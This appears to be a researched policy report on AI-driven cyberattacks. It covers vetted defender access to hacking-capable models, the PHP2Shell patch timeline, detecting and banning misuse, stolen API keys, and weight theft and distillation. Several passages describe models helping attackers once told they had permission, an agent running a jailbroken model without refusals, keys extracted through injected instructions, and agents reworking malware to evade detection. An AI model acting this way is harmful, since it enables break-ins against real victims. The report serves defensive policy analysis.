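A developer whose model is ahead of anything attackers can get elsewhere can let defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. By the time attackers have a comparable model, many of the flaws they would have used should be gone. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that such a head start suits hacking capabilities unusually well because they are so useful for defence.

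### Who gets access

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, it let 11 partners use the model, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised these groups up to $100 million in free use. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026).

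In August Anthropic offered Mythos 5 inside security products, so that a customer receives a suggested patch or an alert but can't give the model instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the worst misuse happens when someone can steer the model directly.

Since October 6, other defenders have been able to apply for direct access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

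| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The highest-risk techniques | Up to 25 | None |

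Individuals show government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team access must also prove that it does red-team testing, for example with an industry accreditation, and confirm that it runs background checks. The American government helps review every application for the Specialized tier. Glasswing's members are moving to that tier.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now belongs to Daybreak, a set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations and makes some models refuse fewer requests. Daybreak Red is for organisations only and adds models specialised for hacking, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. Individuals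 must pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but the figures aren't comparable because OpenAI's includes the lower tier.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in what they offer independent researchers. Anthropic lets approved researchers use its Mythos models with looser safeguards for defensive work. OpenAI gives such researchers fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, whose safeguards it loosens only under Daybreak Red.

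Both companies also watch what approved users do. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that staff can review automated warnings. Organisations that already have an exemption do not have to agree to this, so Anthropic has less to examine if one of them misuses the model. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses it has approved. Under its terms, most customers must also pay for harm to others if someone misuses their access.

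### Where vetting falls short

Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Stricter checks on Glasswing's members would probably not have prevented this. Anthropic now asks Red Team applicants to use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant sign-in methods, which make stolen access harder to use. But applicants attest to these controls themselves, and the controls don't secure Anthropic's own vendors.

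Anthropic also didn't learn its users' nationality through vetting, so approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else under the June order against foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry. The same order would probably cause trouble today, because Anthropic checks the identity of the person who applies, but an organisation's administrator can add colleagues later.

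Mistakes also shut out people who should qualify. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says Anthropic's programme admitted them instantly. The researcher says OpenAI refused them access even though they passed its identity check, and its support staff could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, and neither company publishes how many qualified applicants it rejects.

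The rules deliberately exclude some legitimate defenders. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A newer firm without such proof is therefore excluded, however skilled its staff are. Volunteers who maintain free software can apply to both companies as individuals, but not for the tiers meant for offensive testing. Daybreak isn't available in every country.

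### How widely to share

Attackers have often ignored small water companies and clinics because breaking in wasn't worth a skilled person's time. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that automation changes that. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) names small operators in water, energy, health care and local government as particularly exposed. These operators are also the least likely to have staff who can use a hacking model. This is the best argument for wide access, and for delivering it through products that small operators already use. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help over six months, with priority for such operators.

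Wide access also limits the power of the companies that grant it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. European governments complained in the spring that a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

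The argument for narrow access is that each new member gives a thief another way in. If each organisation had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 39 percent with 50 members and 87 percent with 200. The White House reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, but Anthropic added more than twice as many in June after working with the government.

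The developer can close a leaked account once it notices the leak. Until then, the tiers limit the damage, because an intruder using a Defense account still faces blocks on writing exploits. Wide access to defensive work and narrow access to exploit writing therefore seems a reasonable compromise. However, it can hinder defenders in the last stage of a repair, when they may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

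### From discovery to patch: PHP

PHP's maintainers received the first report of the flaws on August 1, and a patch came out 81 days later. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites whose server language can be identified.

When a request used too much memory, PHP abandoned it and began to clean up, treating half-finished data as complete. An attacker who caused this at exactly the right moment could run code on the server without a password. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the security company Calif found the flaws with help from an AI model, but that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Researchers at Wiz, another security company that found the flaws, thought that turning them into an attack was close to the limit of what people could do unaided. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell*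 (2026) quotes them as saying that AI had substantially lowered that barrier.

The dates below come from *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026); *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler; *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (TechRadar, 2026); *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic; Yoshimasa's *PHPの脆弱性対応の舞台裏、今後選ばれる技術の条件とは*, which cites the newspaper Nikkei; and *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Times are in UTC.

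| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | PHP's maintainers already know of the underlying weakness |
| August 1, 2026 | They receive the first report; a second team finds the flaws independently that month |
| October 17 | An Amazon decoy records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | The flaws' reference numbers leak; Calif posts a video of its attack by mistake; PHP moves the patch forward a day |
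| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes the fix more than six hours early |
| October 21, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patch |
| October 24 | 48 percent of PHP sites still lack it |
| October 30 | Earliest known attacks on security gateways made by Check Point |
| November 19 | PHP fixes 18 more flaws, seven of them critical |

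The AI-assisted search was quicker than the repair work. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The team had debated for two years how to correct the weakness without breaking other people's extensions, and had not thought it urgent. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) acknowledges that budget constraints had narrowed a 2024 security review of the code.

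Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated attack three months before Kimi K3 did, so a repair that takes 81 days could use up most of that head start. Somebody apparently had an exploit before the patch was ready, because Amazon's decoy recorded an attempt on October 17. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

The maintainers had given suppliers the fix in advance so that users could install it as soon as it became public. But Chainguard released it early, which let attackers study the fix while most users still had no patch, as the PHP Foundation complained in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

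Once the patch was out, thousands of administrators each had to install it. One volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no update that day. Worse, 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported. The maintainers produced minimal fixes for a few of these, but none for version 7.3 or earlier.

OVHcloud's *php2shell* shows how much a large host can do for its customers. The company wrote its own fixes for eight abandoned versions and protected more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers without the owners having to do anything. A clinic running an old version on its own server had no team to write such fixes.

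### What the attackers achieved

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline if they couldn't patch them. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took sites down, and parts of Wikipedia also went offline. Three weeks later, companies had recorded millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) suggested that the security industry may have overreacted.

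The low number doesn't settle that question. It is partly due to servers placing code at random locations in memory, which makes this attack hard to carry out reliably, and many of the exploits in circulation didn't work. Patching and shutdowns must also have prevented some break-ins, though nobody knows how many. Some thefts may have left no trace, because one version of the attack could read passwords from memory without installing anything.

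The worst documented case involved a network affiliated with the American government. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, the intruder used the flaws to get into a firewall, decrypted a stored password and then tried passwords on every user account. Installing the patch afterwards would not have disabled the stolen password, so the owner also had to change it, which is slow and often breaks other systems.

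### More flaws than people to fix them

PHP's maintainers were dealing with a few flaws at a time. In the same month, Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help. A company administrator who spent ten minutes reading about each flaw would need nearly six working weeks. Most companies can only install the whole update and hope that nothing important stops working.

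According to the Center for AI Safety, Google's threat researchers found that the number of software flaws disclosed each month doubled in 2026 because of AI. The researcher Jerry Gamblin counted 100,000 flaws published in the first 322 days of 2026, or about 310 a day, according to The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026). The first 100,000 flaws on record took 18 and a half years to accumulate.

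These counts exaggerate the danger, since the flaws existed before anyone published them and attackers have historically used only 5 or 6 percent of those discovered. At that rate, attackers would use 5,000 to 6,000 of this year's 100,000. But the rate comes from a time when an expert needed days or weeks to write an exploit, and a model that can write one in hours could raise the rate.

Developers have mostly paid for more searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's original commitment to Glasswing included $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in credits for using its model. The donations would employ about 27 maintainers for a year at $150,000 each. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, also consists of credits. Credits can help with repairs because models also write patches, but somebody still has to check the patches. Anthropic's scanning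 product requires a person to approve every one.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet is closer to what PHP needed. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In October it led the team that wrote the PHP fixes. This is good evidence that an AI company can add repair capacity in an emergency, but PHP is among the most prominent free software projects, and a small library with one unpaid maintainer might wait much longer for such help.

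### Can patching keep up?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer expects defenders to be able to patch every bug and thinks they will have to "completely switch the defense model". One of his reasons is that AI may find flaws that defenders don't plan for, such as those in hardware. Anthropic is more hopeful. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it says it hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage.

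Independent writers are closer to Altman on the near future. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that costs may also favour attackers, but still calls it essential to use AI quickly to find and fix flaws.

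Yoshimasa, who runs a Japanese PHP company, thinks widely used programs such as PHP and Linux should become safer for everyone who uses them once AI has gone over them thoroughly. This assumes that flaws run out faster than new models become able to find subtler ones. PHP's November update is a discouraging sign, because at least five of the 18 flaws again involved PHP using memory it had already released. Fixing such mistakes one at a time can take years. Meserole suggests having AI rewrite old programs in languages that prevent many memory errors.

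Patching works much better when owners don't have to do it themselves. The maker of vBulletin, a program for running discussion forums, released a patch on November 19, and a researcher published details of the flaw on December 1. The first attempted attacks came about 26 hours later, according to Fastly's *Detecting CVE-2026-137330 vBulletin2Shell* (2026). Forums on the maker's cloud service already had the patch. Other owners had 12 days to install it before the details were published, which is plenty of time for an automatic update but not for an owner who checks once a month.

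Altman is probably right about old devices and abandoned software, since there may be no patch to install. Their owners need defences that still work when a flaw remains. Most of the confirmed PHP break-ins involved Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Closing off those pages would probably have kept the attackers out even without the patch.

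## Detecting and stopping misuse after release

Some attackers get past the refusals, classifiers and identity checks. The developer then has to find them among its honest users and cut them off, ideally before they do much damage. At Anthropic, a threat-intelligence team does this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the team investigates real cases of misuse and uses them to improve the company's defences.

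### From log to ban

Detection starts with logs of what users asked, what the model answered and which tools it ran. Automated detectors score the activity on each account, and investigators examine the most worrying accounts. They also look for other accounts controlled by the same people, which may share payment details, internet addresses or files. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a propaganda case in which about 70 news websites that looked independent used the same hosting, so investigators could trace them all to one account.

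Outside evidence also helps AI companies investigate misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company linked some malware developers to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the developers had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. Sometimes an outsider supplies the first clue, as when a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

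Once investigators are confident, they ban the accounts and share what they know with people who can limit the damage. After banning suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, Anthropic contacted governments, other companies and the victims. The investigators then use what they have learned to build new detectors, which make it easier to catch other users who behave the same way.

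### Why a divided attack is hard to see

A criminal who wants a program that steals passwords can ask separately for code that reads a browser's saved passwords, code that compresses and uploads files, and code that runs whenever the computer starts. Password managers, backup programs and chat apps need the same code. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, Russian-speaking users asked ChatGPT for step-by-step coding help after it blocked their direct requests for malware.

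Scoring an account over many sessions works because weak evidence adds up. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as honest users to make each suspicious request. If each request is independent evidence, attackers would hold about 0.05 percent of the accounts with one such request and 61 percent of the accounts with six.

If the attacker spreads the six requests evenly over three accounts, each account has two, and the figure drops to about one in 400, so investigators put a lot of work into linking accounts. Even when the accounts are linked, the 61 percent is too optimistic, because a professional tester might make all six requests for good reasons.

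Linking accounts doesn't help when the attacker divides the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that more and more of the groups the company bans seem to use several AI models. Each company may then see too few suspicious requests to act on, unless the companies share what they know.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore leaves out attackers Anthropic missed and those it banned but knew little about.

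Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. About 67 percent used AI to develop malware, 65 percent to disguise files or code, and 55 percent to weaken a target's defences. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, which would give a score of zero to a user with working malware and no known victim. Because the components are added, however, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

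The share of the accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share could also have risen because Anthropic caught fewer minor offenders, so the percentages alone don't prove that the number of dangerous users grew.

Another source gives some support for the trend. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public ledger of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. In the ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), AI carried out attack work itself, with or without some human direction, in 13 of 80 incidents in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to November 17. The ledger isn't fully independent of the earlier source, because it includes cases that AI companies published.

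The study's most useful finding for monitoring is that some obvious warning signs barely predict an account's risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. The user's technical skill predicted risk only slightly better. The choice of product didn't help either. Although 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, risk scores were similar for users of the chatbot, Claude Code and the API.

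A detector that counted techniques would not have distinguished the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 from dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group got the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as those accounts did. Unlike them, it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out one stage of the attack after another.

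Using AI to move through a network was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. This difference may partly reflect how Anthropic designed the score. Because every account in the study had been banned, the results don't show how to distinguish an attacker from a professional tester who does the same thing.

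Anthropic used the findings to expand its classifiers and probes, and is developing detectors for attacks that run through many steps without human decisions.

### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a selection of the most notable hacking cases, and in most of them the attackers had done serious damage before they lost access.

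| Attackers | What they achieved |
|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members | Broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
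| French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 political and related targets |
| Russian-speaking criminals | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

The Russian-speaking spies also had AI agents that checked whether security products could detect their malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Microsoft saw part of the same operation from the victims' side. In July it published a report on how intruders were using hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, which Anthropic later identified as one of the group's methods. Each company had evidence that the other would have found useful.

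Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Google has an unusually broad view of misuse because it runs Gemini and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, so it can learn about attacks that use other companies' models. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group that planned to use a zero-day exploit on a large scale. Google believed the group had developed it with AI, though probably not with Gemini. Google worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

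Google's later reports describe faster attacks. *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (Financial Express, 2026) describes a campaign, run by several AI agents on stolen infrastructure, that could compromise thousands of passwords and other credentials in six hours. In November, Google described the first case it had seen of an AI framework turning patches into working exploits without human involvement, according to am730's *Google威脅情報報告：首見AI助理毋須人類介入 自動開發出漏洞攻擊*. Google disabled the accounts it found misusing Gemini.

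Microsoft's October and November reports on the ARTEX campaigns show the value of monitoring victims' systems as well as the requests sent to a model.

OpenAI's recent reports contain less about hacking. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI's June threat report, covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns and no break-ins. In October, the company banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations and reported them to the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, or about two a month. That number can't be compared with Anthropic's 832 because one network may include many accounts.

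### Stolen keys and the companies in between

Many people use a model through another company's product. The product's software sends each request with an API key, a long string of characters that the model's developer uses to identify which customer to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at that customer's expense.

A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks. Using the key also hides the thief, because the activity appears under the customer's name. The French-speaking activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys, then switched between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. A member of the ShinyHunters group used another company's key for about three weeks.

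When an attacker uses a stolen API key, banning the customer would punish the victim of the theft, so the developer or the customer has to cancel the key instead. Cancelling it does little to stop a thief who has other keys. Security Affairs' *Google* describes a black market in stolen keys, and Google reported in May that attackers also register accounts automatically and move between free trials.

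Some supposed resellers defraud their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. Other criminals extracted keys from legitimate AI services by hiding instructions in the text those services processed.

The power to ban someone depends on how that person reaches the model. These are the usual arrangements, though contracts can change them:

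| Route to the model | Who has the logs | Who can cut off the user |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Through a cloud platform that hosts the model | The platform; the developer only if the contract allows it | The platform |
| Through an app built on the model | The app's maker knows the user; the model's host may see only the app's requests | The app's maker; the host may have to block the whole app |
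| With a stolen key | The same companies as for the key's owner | The owner or the company that issued the key can cancel it |
| On a private copy of an open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody outside |

Suppose an app sends requests from all its 10,000 users through one API key. The AI developer sees a single customer with highly varied traffic, so it can easily overlook one attacker. If it does notice the attacker, its only immediate remedy may be to block the key, which also cuts off 9,999 innocent users. The app's maker can solve this by attaching a pseudonym for the user to each request. The AI developer can then score users separately and report a suspicious one without learning that person's name.

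A company that builds on a model therefore needs to guard its keys, watch for unexplained spending, keep logs that connect requests with users, and answer quickly when the developer reports a problem. Cloud platforms need to do the same for their customers. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists cases from 2024 and 2025 in which attackers hijacked access to Amazon's and Microsoft's AI services.

Private models attract thieves for the same reasons. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent caught by the decoy that searches for other people's models and uses them to attack. The Israeli news site ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group installed open-weight models in its victims' own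 cloud accounts. In such cases, the victim may be the only one able to notice.

### What the bans missed

A company's list of bans covers only the misuse it caught, so the list can grow because detection has improved, misuse has increased, or both. Learning what the company missed requires finding attackers in another way.

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected records that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini and colleagues (2026) found that most attackers could persuade the models to help without any sophisticated trick, often just by saying they had permission. One model objected to helping someone who attacked websites by flooding them with traffic, but by then the person already had the tools.

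Records left behind by attackers are better evidence of misuse that companies missed than the companies' own reports, although they come only from attackers careless enough to leave them. They also don't show whether the developer later banned the account, so they are strong evidence that safeguards failed at the time of the request but weaker evidence that monitoring failed afterwards.

Outsiders also exposed two of the autumn's larger campaigns. About a week after the first attacks began, Fagerland, the NorForge researcher, found the hacker who used Cairn. In November, Malbear Labs reported an attack on a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that Malbear found more than 70 session transcripts in an unprotected folder. The AI agent ran on a DeepSeek model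 for more than two weeks, and the transcripts contained no refusals. Malbear didn't say whether it had confirmed the agent's claims with the victims.

Neither case shows that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI failed to notice an attacker using its own models. If the hackers bought access from a company that hosts DeepSeek's models, that company had the best chance of stopping them. If they ran the models themselves, nobody else had logs of how they used them.

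It can also be hard to tell which company should have noticed. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an attacker who got into the control panels of 429 websites. Anthropic makes Claude Code, but the tool can also run other companies' models, as Fagerland thinks it did in the Cairn campaign.

Even a correct ban may only interrupt an attack. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a banned group, probably Russian, that came back to make propaganda. Talos watched another user abandon a model that refused and finish the work with an uncensored one. PromptSpy, Android malware that uses Gemini, lets its makers replace its API key remotely. If Google cancels one key, they can send another to phones they have already infected.

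Bans still slow attackers down and cost them money, and losing access to a much better model could set them back further. But a company that reports only the number of accounts it banned leaves out how many of those users soon returned.

### How long to keep the logs

Keeping logs longer helps investigators link accounts and reconstruct slow attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the company traced one model-copying campaign back to the first week of July and described it publicly on September 30. An investigator who opened such a case in September with only 30 days of logs could not have followed it back to July.

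But almost everything in those logs comes from innocent people, and it may include medical questions, legal problems and a company's unpublished code. Extending retention from 30 days to 90 would roughly triple the number of conversations that a thief, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose. The Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI shows that AI companies can't assume their own systems are safe.

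A developer could reduce that cost by keeping only suspicious sessions for longer. If it kept flagged sessions for a year and everything else for 30 days, and its classifiers flagged 4 percent of sessions, it would hold about as much data as 43 days of full logs, or 12 percent of a full year's logs.

That seems much better than keeping everything, but it can lose evidence of the misuse that is hardest to detect. If an attacker divides the work into harmless-looking requests, the classifiers may flag none of them, and the developer deletes the evidence after 30 days. Short summaries of each account's activity could preserve some of it while revealing less than full conversations, though the developer would still be keeping records about innocent users. Developers that want longer retention should show how many cases they could not have solved without the older data.

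### Measuring whether monitoring keeps pace

The most useful measure of monitoring is time to detection, which runs from the first harmful request until the developer notices. Developers should also measure the time until they cut off access. At the Cairn hacker's pace, each day of delay would allow more than four further break-ins.

Published cases give only fragments of this:

| Case | What the dates show |
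|---|---|
| Cairn campaign | Began September 25; outside researcher saw it from about October 2 |
| Attack on European telecom | Ran for more than two weeks |
| ShinyHunters member | Used one stolen key for about three weeks |
| French-speaking activist | Ran on stolen keys for a month |

The last three figures show how long the misuse continued, which may be longer than the developer took to notice it. Even so, these periods are long compared with the time an attack can take. One ShinyHunters break-in went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a team that responded within a day would have been too late to prevent it, but could have protected the next victim.

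Developers should publish their median time to detect misuse and the time within which they caught 90 percent of the cases they detected. Both figures would leave out attackers who were never found, so a company that caught only the least skilled attackers, but did so within an hour, would appear to perform very well.

The share of cases that outsiders found first would help correct for that. Suppose security companies independently find 50 accounts that attackers used, and the developer had already banned 30 of them. The developer then probably catches about 60 percent of such accounts, so if it had banned 1,000 in total, it probably missed about 670 others. This estimate likely overstates the developer's success, because careless attackers are probably easier for everyone to find, but it would be far more informative than the number of bans alone.

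No major developer appears to publish either figure regularly. *AI Hacking Incidents* comes closest to a common record. By November 17 it listed 289 reported attacks, but only 119 of the entries include the model's name, and 201 had a single independent publisher. Its headline figures don't separate cases that a developer noticed first from those that outsiders reported to the developer.

Security companies could start filling that gap themselves. When they recover an attacker's account details, as Talos may be able to do from its logs, they could ask the developer whether it had already banned the account and, if so, when, and then publish the answer.

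## Stolen, copied and openly released models

Classifiers, identity checks and bans work only on requests that pass through the developer's servers. An attacker can get around them by stealing the weights or by using a rival model trained on the protected model's answers. Most attackers don't need to do either, because companies publish capable models that anyone can download.

### Stealing the weights

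*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels that are the usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional trying an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
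| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developers' published security targets have been towards the lower end of the scale. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended about SL2 for models that reach its threshold for help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. That year Anthropic adopted protections against organised criminals, but not against the most capable state hackers or sophisticated insiders, which puts its target somewhere near SL3. These targets don't prove that either company would have passed a test at that level.

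One of Anthropic's protections is a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes files as large as model weights slow to steal. At 10 megabits a second, for example, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days, which would give staff time to notice.

RAND's budgets probably now overstate what an attack costs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company that does sensitive research. Two OpenAI models took over the company's research domain in every run they completed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. An attacker no longer needs ten experienced people to attempt a theft, although an AI company should be much harder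 to steal from than the simulated one.

Anthropic announced stronger measures on November 30, when it also delayed its next training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments, because a thief who learned its training methods could build a model without stealing one.

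Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This shows that the company can repair many flaws, but outsiders can't tell how much safer the weights are without knowing how many of the flaws were serious or how many others remain unfixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. If so, developers that haven't searched as hard probably have thousands of flaws left to fix.

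Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. This stops attackers from getting in through flaws in a supplier's product, as the Hacktron researchers did when they reached OpenAI's code through a bug in forum software it had bought. But only Anthropic will test and maintain the replacement, whereas thousands of organisations test a popular program every day.

### Copying a model through its answers

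Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distil those models too, without access to their weights, if it can open enough accounts to collect the answers.

Anthropic attributes the largest copying campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. It alleges that they had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. The same instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba allegedly used the transcripts to train three versions of Qwen.

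In an earlier letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. The 3,500 accounts are only those active at the peak.

Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the June accusation. It did not immediately respond in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, offers the nearest thing to a defence. He calls distillation a common technique and the accusation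 an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has since accused SenseTime of training on transcripts it bought from data vendors.

The American government supports the general charge. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named Alibaba among six Chinese companies that had extracted billions of tokens since 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own records, which outsiders can't check.

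Just Security points out that it is hard to measure from outside how much hacking ability a student gains this way. Anthropic says its experiments show that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. Distillation does not copy the teacher's safeguards. The teacher's classifiers are separate programs on the original developer's servers, and the student learns to refuse only if its own developer trains it to.

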